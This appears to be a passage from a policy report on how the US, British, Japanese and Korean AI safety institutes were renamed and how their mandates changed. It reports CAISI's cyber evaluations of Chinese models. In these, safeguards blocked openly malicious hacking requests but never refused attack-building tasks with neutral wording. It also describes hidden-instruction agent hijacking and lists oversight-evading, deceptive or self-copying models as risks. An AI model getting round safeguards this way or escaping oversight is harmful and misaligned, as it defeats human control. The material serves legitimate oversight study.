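CAISI's public evaluations since the change have concentrated on Chinese models. The first, in 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with leading American models on 19 benchmarks and found that they did significantly worse on technical measures and value for money, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. It was also the most capable Chinese model the center had tested by then.

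The most detailed of these evaluations is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The staff downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. To check their setup, they first reproduced two scores that Z.ai had reported. They then compared the model with American models on tests of hacking, software, science and mathematics. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

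| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
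| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The models' scores on the science questions barely differ because all of them are above 90%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so no developer can have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

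To estimate how far behind a model is, CAISI combines many tests using item response theory, a statistical method also used in school exams. It estimates a model's ability from the tasks the model solves and how hard each one is. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with an even chance of solving one would succeed about ten times in eleven if it scored 400 points higher. By this measure GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

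CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with thirty requests for hacking help that had a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when they used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack without any stated malicious purpose, over as many as 300 turns. The safeguards apparently respond to wording that sounds criminal and miss the dangerous work. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

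The evaluators tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, by putting 31 publicly available attacks into emails, calendar entries and documents. None worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that searched for new attacks had more success, but GLM-5.2 still seemed to resist its attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed ones. These figures understate the risk in one respect, because CAISI measured only what a user could do by typing requests, and anyone who downloads a model can retrain it until it stops refusing.

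The center has orders to assess adversaries, so it might be expected to find fault with Chinese models, which is a reason for caution in reading its report. But the report praises GLM-5.2 as well as criticizing it, and its method is open enough for outsiders to challenge. Most of its contents would have suited an institute with "safety" in its name.

The two renamed institutes also work together. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3 before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights, and put out NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about twenty machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished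 the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders watching it, so even a complete attack does not mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. On another test, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

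### What CAISI can see of American models

CAISI uses American models as the standard of comparison in these evaluations. To test ability, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters that run alongside a model and block dangerous requests or answers. Developers leave them on for the public, so CAISI had the developers' cooperation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only in a limited way, to help trusted defenders find weaknesses before attackers had similar models.

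CAISI tested the models only with the refusals their developers had trained into them. Its scores may therefore understate what a model could do for someone who had stolen the weights and retrained it.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that added a second route. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the order as a reduced version of an earlier plan. Developers submit new models for voluntary review and face no mandatory testing. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the government can have access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and Lawfare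 argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice.

The US government probably has more access to American models than it did in 2024, but it is less clear that CAISI is the body using that access. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists criticised Executive Order 14409, which appears to be the June order, for relying on trust in institutions over evidence that others can verify. The order provides for classified benchmarks and "trusted partners", but the Federation objected that nobody had set criteria for becoming a partner. It wanted NIST to write them in consultation with the National Security Agency and the government's cyber-defence agency. CAISI also lost its director in July, as this system was taking shape.

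### Has the American center stopped publishing?

CAISI has continued to publish research, so the Associated Press's statement that it has stopped, which ABC News carried, is wrong if taken literally. On 17 September the center published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which it found to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October NIST, the cyber-defence agency and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when companies train and test AI agents, according to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). On 24 November the center asked for comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives its user, such as how much further a novice gets with a chemical recipe by using the model.

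The October practices are also evidence that the center works on more than its task list covers. They apply to agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, especially unreleased models and those with weakened safeguards. An incident in that setting could easily involve an agent doing something its developers never wanted, so the center is dealing with at least part of the loss-of-control problem.

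The complaint still has substance. The missing reports that members of Congress asked about in August were probably those on American companies' models. The only joint pre-release test on NIST's list of the center's publications dates from when both the British and the American bodies still had "Safety" in their names. The later evaluations of named models on the list are all of Chinese models. They include American models' scores for comparison, but nobody outside the government can tell from those scores whether CAISI found a fault in an American model before release, or whether the company fixed it. In early November the administration was also refusing to release information about the June framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

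This makes the reported link to the White House more serious. Critics told the Associated Press that officials there could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money, and they may be right. But without published results on American models, outsiders would have no way to notice interference.

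### Retreat or rebranding

The American change divided opinion from the start. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise expected the center to keep evaluating safety, with more attention to AI's commercial potential. Carvao saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. A year later, Stanciuc judged the renaming "more than cosmetic".

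The disagreement depends on what one takes the core mission to be. If it is finding out whether models can help people hack or make weapons, CAISI has clearly continued it, with better access to American models than any ordinary customer has, and the new name is mostly cosmetic. If the mission is to give the public an independent check on the companies building the most powerful models, the center has retreated, because it no longer publishes the results that would provide one. Its new work on foreign competition does not make up for that. The claim that the center has retreated is right about openness, much weaker about topics, and mostly wrong about access.

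The case that Britain's institute retreated from its earlier work is weak. It formally gave up bias, which was probably never a large part of its work, and took on crime. It still studies persuasion and loss of control, tests models before release and publishes some of its findings. Kyle's department kept some of the work on bias. A critic could still fairly say that the renaming gave a government that wanted to stop this work a quiet way to do it, since the new name doesn't suggest the subject.

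Both governments inherited the institutes they renamed. Britain changed its ruling party in July 2024 and the United States changed its president in January 2025, and both new administrations wanted AI policy to look friendlier to growth. The new names show what each government wanted its institute to stand for, but they are a poor guide to how much the institute changed. The American institute kept most of its testing but became much less open, while the British one changed little except its list of priorities. A government that keeps the name may have changed the tasks as much or more. Japan and South Korea set out their institutes' tasks in cabinet papers and in law.

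## Whether the Japanese and Korean mandates stayed the same

The simplest explanation for the old names is that the institutes kept their old tasks, which is roughly true of South Korea but not of Japan from 2026 onwards. The explanation also assumes that a name describes an institute's tasks, so a government that doesn't change the tasks has no need to change the name. That assumption is doubtful in both countries.

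### Japan's three tasks of 2024

J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024 with three responsibilities, which the government called provisional. In the English of METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a release by the economy ministry with the Cabinet Office and IPA, they were roughly these:

- to research and examine criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety;
- to examine methods of evaluation;
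- to work with related institutes abroad, such as the British and American ones.

None of the three tasks is to evaluate a model. "Examine" translates the Japanese *kentō*, which officials use for studying a question before anyone settles it. A longer paper that AISI Japan and the Cabinet Office issued that month divides the first task into surveys, guidance and the design of a test environment. The surveys were to cover standards, checking tools, ways to counter false information, and the links between AI and cybersecurity. The first deadlines were for documents: a translation of an American risk-management framework by the end of March, a list of the aspects of safety to evaluate by July, and a draft red-teaming procedure by August.

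An appendix to the paper describes the plans for Britain's institute, which was to run its own evaluations, free of commercial pressure. Its priorities were AI with both civilian and military uses, AI with large effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and behaviour that people cannot control. Japanese officials therefore knew what a testing institute would look like, but they set up something more modest.

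The National Security Secretariat, the police agency and the defence ministry were all on J-AISI's founding list of participating bodies, so their presence today is not evidence that J-AISI has changed direction. One of the five original teams in J-AISI's own secretariat was also a security team, although its listed job was to study ways of countering false information.

### Takaichi's instruction

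AISI Japan kept its three tasks after Britain and the United States renamed their institutes. The secretariat still listed them on 22 January 2026 in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), a set of slides about the institute and its results, but by then the prime minister had asked for much more.

On 19 December 2025 Takaichi Sanae told the government's AI strategy headquarters that AI bears directly on industrial competitiveness and national security. The second of her six instructions was to drastically strengthen J-AISI. Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced the wording in its April plan. Takaichi cited growing anxiety about the safety of AI and set a goal of 200 staff, on a par with Britain. She told two ministers, Onoda for AI strategy and Akazawa for the economy, to bring in people from every ministry, industry and universities, and to take every possible measure for "AI security".

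That instruction contains all the vocabulary that Britain had argued over ten months earlier. Prime Minister Takaichi referred to public anxiety about *anzensei*, used the institute's name, which contains *sēfuti*, and asked for AI *sekyuriti*. She did not define *sekyuriti*, which may have meant protecting AI systems from attack, the usual Japanese sense, or something closer to the British one. Either way, she gave the institute a security goal while calling it by its safety name.

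The policy group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party that wanted the Cabinet Office to help supervise J-AISI published its proposals on the same day, in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). Its two urgent goals were for developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release, and for the institute to get better at evaluating cybersecurity, covering both attacks by AI and defence with it. The group did not propose renaming J-AISI, though it used the British institute as its benchmark for both quality and size. It wanted J-AISI to have 60 staff as a first step, with people sent from every ministry and salaries that could exceed civil-service pay.

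The economy ministry's January 2026 funding plan for AISI Japan lists the three original tasks as the institute's work "so far". The plan adds guides and testing tools for AI agents, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). The ministry worried that nobody in Japan was properly equipped to respond when an advanced system failed and the cause was hard to find, and that this would discourage companies from using AI. Its stated goal for the whole programme was to raise private investment in AI.

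### The plan of April 2026

The Cabinet Office's draft plan of 7 April 2026 turned these demands into a new list of activities.

| | February 2024 | April 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | examine how to evaluate AI safety | have the information and technology needed to provide trustworthy AI, and make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI |
| Standards | study standards and write guidance | extend the guidance to agents, robots and single industries, and help to set up independent certification |
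| Evaluation | study methods | evaluate models itself, including whether people could put a new model to seriously harmful use |
| Cyber-attacks | survey AI and cybersecurity | collect reports of incidents, share them with security bodies and plan a joint response with industry |
| Support for government action | no separate task | help with official investigations, and advise on keeping dangerous AI out of circulation |
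| Work abroad | cooperate with other institutes | lead international coordination, and evaluate AI that causes international concern |

The largest change is in the row on evaluation. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to build a test environment with its partner laboratories and then use it on new products from companies that have cooperation agreements with the institute. It would test language models first, followed by agents and AI that controls machines. A roadmap running to fiscal 2028 gives deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with making chemical and biological weapons as examples of what to test for. Help with making such weapons is among the dangers for which Britain chose the word "security", but copyright infringement has little to do with either safety or security.

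Under the plan, J-AISI would share incident information with the National Cybersecurity Office, the National Security Secretariat, the defence ministry and the economy ministry. It would define its national-security role in consultation with the cybersecurity office, the defence ministry and the police, and use the government's security-clearance system to control sensitive material. The police and the defence ministry had sat on J-AISI's committees for two years, but the founding paper gave the institute no work of this kind with them.

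J-AISI's support for investigations comes from Japan's AI Act of 2025, which provides for the government to collect information, investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and work out countermeasures. J-AISI would supply technical knowledge about deepfakes, breaches of intellectual property, and discrimination in schools and hiring caused by false information or bias. Japan therefore added bias to its institute's duties a year after the British government said its own institute would not focus on it.

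In-house evaluation can be seen as part of the old mandate, which the government is only now funding. It can pass for the next stage of the second task of 2024, since an institute that studies how to test models is presumably meant to test some eventually. The Cabinet Office's own criticism of J-AISI supports this reading. It complained that the institute had written only guides for companies and had not checked AI systems for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer people's opinions or hidden backdoors, and it blamed a shortage of staff and money. Incident response is harder to fit into the old mandate. Official investigations and keeping products out of circulation do not fit at all, because no task on the founding list implies them.

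A better reason for caution is that the plan is a draft and is less ambitious than Takaichi's request. She asked for 200 people, while the roadmap has 60 in the first year and 100 by fiscal 2028. The secretariat's January slides had also given about 100 as the level needed to be comparable with Britain.

### Easiest country in the world for AI

The change of purpose is easier to confirm, because J-AISI used nearly the same slide to describe itself before and after it. In January 2026 the heading gave the institute's role as supporting public and private efforts so that safe and secure use of AI would spread. *JAI-Trust* (Murakami, 2026), the director's 21 May slides for a project to build Japanese benchmarks, replaced that heading with the Cabinet Office's new purpose. The diagram below it, which shows the scope of the work, stayed the same.

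The three roles on the slide changed too. In January they were supporting the government, acting as Japan's hub for AI safety, and working with research laboratories. In May they were:

- spreading good, trustworthy products and services that use AI, with the institute as a hub for safety information;
- speeding up innovation and making Japan's AI industry more competitive, through international standards;
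- preventing events that threaten the nation, such as harm to people's lives and property from the development and spread of AI.

Two of these are mainly about industry and the third is about national security. The phrase about the easiest country in the world comes from the government's basic plan for AI of December 2025, so J-AISI adopted a goal set for the whole economy.

Safety serves this goal by building trust. Companies and the public hold back from AI that they consider unsafe, so an institute that can show which systems deserve confidence helps the industry to sell them. AISI Japan already wrote in June 2024 that everyone who develops or uses AI should recognise its risks and take precautions throughout a system's life, so that safe use would increase. The emphasis has since changed. The stated aim used to include both reducing risk and innovation, while the new purpose has one clause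 about the means of providing trustworthy AI and another about making Japan attractive to developers. Peter Kyle made much the same argument in Munich for an institute with "security" in its name, so trust is not a reason to prefer one word over the other.

The institute's purpose had changed by May, but Murakami's slides are more cautious than the Cabinet Office's plan about testing and national security. They describe the new missions as under consideration and limit the institute's part in national security to a technical contribution. One slide lists "have the ability to evaluate for itself" among the institute's roles, but another mentions only studying how to build an environment for evaluation, which is close to the language of 2024. The slides and the plan differ less on regulation. Murakami repeated the Cabinet Office's line that J-AISI would give technical help with writing rules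 where necessary, including binding laws, though the slide on the new missions mentions only soft law, meaning guidance that companies follow voluntarily.

### South Korea's first description of the work

A slide in the Japanese plan sorts other countries' approaches into types, under the heading of AI *anzen hoshō* (national security) strategies. Britain and the United States build up the state's own ability to evaluate models, the European Union relies on legislation, and South Korea, Singapore and Canada work through open-source software and the research community. The description of South Korea roughly fits what the Korean institute's director promised on its first day.

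At the opening on 27 November 2024, Kim Myung-joo told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to The Asia Business Daily, and promised that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they expanded abroad. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around the institute that day. The newspaper grouped the risks of AI into technical faults such as malfunction and bias, loss of control, and misuse by people, including hacking and deepfakes. Hacking and loss of control were therefore on the Korean agenda under the word *anjeon* before Britain renamed its institute.

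The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission*, an undated page, lists three missions: scientific understanding of AI safety, support for Korean AI companies, and safety policy. The support includes advice on foreign rules, international evaluations and certification. Helping industry was an explicit part of the Korean mandate, while Japan was still describing its institute mainly through evaluation methods. *AI Safety Assessment*, another undated page from the Korean institute, gives two examples of risks that need management at national level: a model that could help somebody make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight by getting round safety mechanisms, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

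The national-security task on the Korea AI Safety Institute's organisation chart looks like the best candidate for a change of mandate, but it is uncertain whether the institute added it in response to the British renaming. The institute's policy page refers to the "National AI Committee", a presidential committee that the government renamed in September 2025. Staff therefore probably wrote the page before then, and it may date from the institute's first months. The mission page lists national security next to consulting, under support for Korean companies. This is probably an accident of layout, because the policy page lists the same five tasks under safety policy.

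### Article 12 of the AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gave the institute a legal basis. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented the institute as part of the national system for promoting AI, alongside the presidential committee.

According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a review of the Act by a Washington think tank, Article 12 places the institute under the science ministry and charges it with analysing risks, developing standards and technology for evaluating safety, and cooperating internationally. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* also lists research into safety risks and cooperation as the institute's work, and the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions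 only its protective purpose. Neither ITIF nor the OECD mentions national security in its description of the article, so that task may be based on the institute's own list of tasks or on the ministry's orders.

These statutory tasks closely match what the institute had set out to do, and they leave it a research body. The Act regulates companies in separate articles, which cover transparency, the safety of very large systems, inspections and fines. In CSET's translation, the Act's first article aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, so the Korean institute also works under a law with an industrial aim. But that aim belongs to the Act as a whole, and the institute's own article is about protection, whereas J-AISI's new purpose itself includes an industrial aim.

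On 30 December 2025 the Assembly approved the first amendment to the Act, which combined nine bills (MLex, *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved*, 2025). The amendment wrote the presidential committee's new name into the law and provided for a separate national AI research institute. Digital Today also listed help for AI start-ups, support for AI professionals and public-sector demand for AI among the changes, but no new task for the safety institute. In the amended Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), the title of Article 7 has the committee's new name, while Article 12 is still titled "AI Safety Institute". South Korea was thus expanding its promotion of AI at the same time as Japan, but it gave the extra work to other bodies.

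Regulations could still change details of the institute's work. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, open for comment from 12 November to 22 December 2025, contained rules on designating and operating the institute, but these do not appear to give it a new purpose.

### From testing before release to harm afterwards

The clearest shift in South Korea came later. In the November 2026 interview with Kim Dong-won, the director, Kim Myung-joo, said that the institute had spent two years building the ability to assess AI before release. The director now wanted it also to take reports from the public of harm in daily life, find the causes and prevent the harm from happening again.

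The institute plans to open an AI safety portal as early as the start of 2027. People will be able to use it to report dangerous cases, and staff will give them information or refer them to the responsible authority. On 12 November 2026, the science ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report faults and risks. Staff check the reports, use them in evaluation and research, and pass them to the companies concerned.

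The director's reason was that AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, so they can harm people who never used them. An agent might delete somebody else's files or spend money on a mistaken judgement. Kim wants a person to approve such actions first, and wants companies to keep logs so that investigators can tell whether the user's instruction or the AI's judgement was at fault. Kim also proposed procedures for getting information about accidents abroad that affect Korean users.

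The ITIF review had recommended something similar a year earlier. It argued that the Act should stop using the computing power used to train a system to decide whether it needs oversight, because computing power is a poor guide to danger. It proposed that the Assembly instead amend Article 12 so that the institute could test systems already in use in sensitive fields, monitor failures and publish the findings. ITIF's call for an amendment suggests that the mandate did not clearly cover work after release. The portal would do part of this work without an amendment. It would collect complaints, which is much less than testing deployed systems, and it would extend the institute's self-assigned task of building an information system that covers AI safety incidents.

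The director's other commitments have hardly changed in two years. Kim still says that the institute does not approve or block releases. Kim's 2024 promise to clear obstacles for exporters is now a plan to have Korean evaluations recognised abroad, so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in every country. The institute has also asked the government for a sealed test facility that Korean companies could share. This would be a new service, but the institute was already meant to help the industry.

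### Whether the name follows the tasks

The tasks that the Cabinet Office gave J-AISI in April 2026 did not put its name under pressure, probably because "safety" covers nearly all of them. J-AISI's official definition of the word already included physical harm, fairness, privacy and protection from attack, so tests for weapons knowledge, biased hiring and cyber-attacks all fit. Copyright fits poorly. Industrial competitiveness fits only as a result of trust, but a name seldom has to mention the benefits that a government expects from the work. The Korean word *anjeon*, in its broad sense, also includes preparing for the damage that AI does after release, so the Korean name did not have to change to cover a harm portal.

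The name "AI Safety Institute" is too broad to show whether an institute's tasks have changed. Comparison with Britain and the United States also suggests that names are a poor guide to tasks, since the four countries include every combination of old or new name with old or new tasks.

| | Kept the name | Changed the name |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks much the same | South Korea | Britain |
| Tasks substantially rewritten | Japan | United States |

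The idea that an institute's name changes when, and only when, its tasks do fits South Korea and the United States but not Britain or Japan. Four countries are too few to rule out a connection, and calling Britain's tasks "much the same" is a judgement, since the government added work on crime and dropped bias. But in these four cases, knowing whether a government had rewritten its institute's tasks would not have helped predict whether it had also renamed the institute.

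In general terms, the Japanese and Korean mandates have not changed since 2024. Both institutes still write standards for evaluating AI, advise the state, work with foreign counterparts and have no power to license a model. But the same was true of the British institute when Britain renamed it, so this continuity cannot explain why Japan and South Korea kept the name.

A steady mandate may explain why Japan did not follow Britain and the United States when they renamed their institutes in 2025, since J-AISI still had its original three tasks. It cannot explain why J-AISI kept its name in 2026, when its mandate was rewritten to add an industrial purpose and a national-security mission. J-AISI could still be renamed as part of the planned change in the law that would make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor, though the plan mentions only the supervision. The explanation fits South Korea better,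 because its institute's purpose and limits have stayed the same and its work on harm after release grew out of a task it already had.

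## Whether keeping the names was a decision

An institute can keep its name because officials considered another and rejected it, or because nobody proposed one. A rejection usually leaves a record, such as a draft, a minister's answer in parliament or a line in a plan explaining why the old name still fits. Neither Japan nor South Korea seems to have produced one. Murakami Akiko and Kim Myung-joo, who direct the two institutes, have both described their foreign counterparts in public without saying why their own institutes kept "safety". No minister or lawmaker appears to have given a reason in the Diet or the National Assembly either.

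Both governments had chances to copy Britain. Peter Kyle announced Britain's new name on 14 February 2025, J-AISI's first anniversary, when Korea AISI was eleven weeks old. Several causes could explain why neither country followed. A cause is documented only if an official gave it as a reason, plausible if it fits the facts but no official has given it, and contradicted if one of the countries behaved in a way that conflicts with it. No cause is documented by that standard, so the remaining question is which plausible cause is strongest.

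### What officials said about the British and American changes

Japan's Cabinet Office devoted a slide to the changes abroad in the April 2026 plan for J-AISI. Under a heading about the major foreign institutes' emphasis on "security" and "standards", it gave the dates of both renamings. According to the Cabinet Office, the British institute had shifted its focus from the transparency, robustness and reliability of models to whether AI could help with cyber-attacks, chemical attacks and crime, and the American one had turned to competitiveness and national security. Kyle had said that the British institute's work would not change, so Japanese officials saw a bigger change than he admitted.

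Those officials then proposed changes to J-AISI's purpose, size, funding and supervision, but not to its name. They had consulted in March 2026, when a working group and officials from the ministries involved each met twice and the Cabinet Office questioned four research bodies. None of the main comments that the Cabinet Office listed afterwards concerns the name. One person complained that Japan had no forum for working out its position abroad on international coordination. If that was right, no meeting was responsible for considering whether J-AISI should follow Britain in changing its name, and the question may never have come up.

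Murakami's slides for a talk in July 2025 did not mention the renamings. Their page on the international network gave the founding dates of the British and American institutes under the old abbreviation, five months after the British change and seven weeks after the American one. The omission was probably not a comment on either change. The same slides placed Japan between American deregulation and European penalties, so the director was willing to draw contrasts with Washington, but he did not include the name among them.

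Choonsik Yoo of the news service MLex interviewed Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, three times in 2025. *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in June, two days after the American announcement, Kim interpreted the new name as a bid for leadership. In Kim's view, the word "center" placed the American body in the middle of the network of institutes. Kim expected the change to have little effect on the network, and did not treat it as a judgment on the word "safety" that other countries had to accept or reject.

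By October Kim thought the leading institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats and towards the malicious use of AI, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). Britain had made a similar argument for its new name, though the institute Kim headed still had the old one.

The nearest thing to a justification is in Kim Myung-joo's (2025) slides for a forum that autumn, *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*, which mark both renamings on a timeline. The next slide has a diagram of the three Korean words *anjeon* (safety), *boan* (the protection of systems) and *anbo* (national security). Kim defines *anjeon* as the institute's statutory purpose, and the diagram seems to connect *boan* with the causes of a risk and *anbo* with how far the damage spreads. On that reading, both kinds of security are parts of safety, and an institute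 named after either would give up part of its subject. However, Kim did not offer this as the reason for keeping the name, and another slide expands AISI as "AI Sherpa Institute" as well as "AI Safety Institute".

A year later, the subject seems to have stopped coming up. Kim Dong-won's November 2026 interview with the director covers the institute's two years and its plans but doesn't mention the names of the British and American institutes.

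### The network drops the word

The two institutes did take part in one decision to drop the word "safety". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with the United States as chair and Britain as secretariat, and Britain became its coordinator a year later. At the network's fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's status report.

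Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus*, reported that the new title followed British-led calls to move away from the old one. Kim confirmed the change and said the network needed to realign its priorities because AI had moved so fast in the year since the network's founding. Later slides from AISI Japan date the change to February 2026, perhaps because the members met again in India that month. But Kim's interview appeared on 9 December, so the earlier date is right.

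Neither institute is known to have objected, though one attached to "safety" on principle would have had reason to. The members' positions before they agreed are not public, so either institute may have consented reluctantly. Kim told Yoo in the same interview that Korea AISI was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan". The director could therefore accept the loss of the word abroad and use it for a new programme at home without apparent discomfort.

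The network's old title also no longer fit its members. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety", and the European Union, France and Kenya had never had bodies called AI Safety Institute. The network's title has to suit all ten members, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's name has to suit only Japan, so the network's change put little pressure on national institutes to change their names. Japanese officials largely kept the old wording even for the network. The institute reported the change in March 2026 under a heading that still used the old title, and in April the Cabinet Office was still writing about the "AISI international network".

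### A name in a Korean statute

South Korea has a legal reason for keeping the name. The National Assembly wrote it into Article 12 of the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven weeks before Britain renamed its institute. The OECD's summary credits the Act with establishing the institute, but under the text Kim Myung-joo quotes, the science minister "may operate" an AI Safety Institute and is not required to.

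The article defines "AI safety" as the protection and trust that the institute exists to maintain, and uses the term in five of the institute's six listed tasks. If the institute had been named the AI Security Institute, the law would still have required it to research AI safety, unless the Assembly had rewritten the whole article.

Lawmakers can rewrite the Act, though. When they amended it in December 2025, they corrected the presidential AI committee's name but left the institute's unchanged. That may have been deliberate, but more likely the committee already had a new name and the institute did not, so only the committee's needed correcting.

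The Assembly had more chances to change the name. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 its members introduced nine bills to amend the Act, which Ahn Se-jun surveyed for the news site iNews24 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). Some were about security. Kim Seong-won of the opposition People Power Party wanted the state to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party wanted companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance, and Chae Hyun-il, from the same party, wanted security reviews before public bodies use AI. In Ahn's account none of the bills concerns the institute's name, so members of both main parties sought more security in the Act without proposing to add the word to the name.

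The law is therefore a plausible reason South Korea kept the name. It made changing the name slower and more public than in Britain, where a minister could do so in a speech, but it did not prevent a change.

J-AISI's name does not seem to be in any statute, so a legal requirement is probably not why Japan kept it. The institute began with an instruction from a prime minister. Murakami's outline of the 2025 AI Act covers a strategy headquarters, a basic plan, and the duties of government, companies and citizens, but no institute. The basic plan that the cabinet approved under the Act in December 2025 calls for strengthening J-AISI, and the name appears in the title of the institute's 2024 partnership agreement with five research bodies. Officials could probably amend both documents without a vote in the Diet.

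Renaming the Japan AI Safety Institute would take a good deal of agreement. The institute complains that its multi-layered governance makes it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. But a minister who wanted a new name could have got one. If no minister cared, none of the dozen ministries and agencies involved had much reason to raise the issue.

### A new government in Seoul

Britain renamed its institute about seven months after a change of governing party, and the United States did so less than five months after one. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* connected the new British name with the Labour government's enthusiasm for AI.

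Japan fits the pattern, since Kishida Fumio, the prime minister who ordered J-AISI's creation, and Takaichi Sanae, who ordered its expansion, both came from the Liberal Democratic Party. South Korea does not, because Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election on 3 June 2025 and replaced the conservative administration that had opened Korea AISI. Lutnick announced the American change the same day, so in its first week the new Korean government had a fresh example from its closest ally and an inherited institute just over six months old.

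The new government was also willing to change names, and it renamed the presidential AI committee in September 2025. It kept the institute's director, whom the previous government had appointed, and the institute's funding rose sharply for 2026, according to Yoo. The government would probably not have done both if it disliked what its predecessor had built.

A change of party therefore doesn't always lead to a new name. Names can also change without a change of party, as when the same American administration renamed its center again in 2026. A new government can still give someone a reason to look at the name. In London, Kyle disliked it because he wanted to separate the institute from arguments about free speech, and in Washington, Lutnick disliked it because he objected to what he called censorship. There's no evidence that Korean ministers associated *anjeon* ("safety") with either dispute,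 and a politician would gain little from removing such an ordinary word.

### Agencies that already had "security"

Other bodies in Japan and South Korea were already working on security when the AI institutes opened, so putting "security" in the institutes' names could have looked like an attempt to take over that work.

The case that keeping the name was a decision is strongest in South Korea. On 7 July 2026 the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), which deals with online security, published a guide to red-teaming AI systems for security. It did so with the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency*. The ministry also supervises Korea AISI, so it had an agency for *boan* (security) and an institute for *anjeon* (safety), and it published the security guide with the agency. Renaming the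 institute for *boan* would have blurred a division that the ministry was still using.

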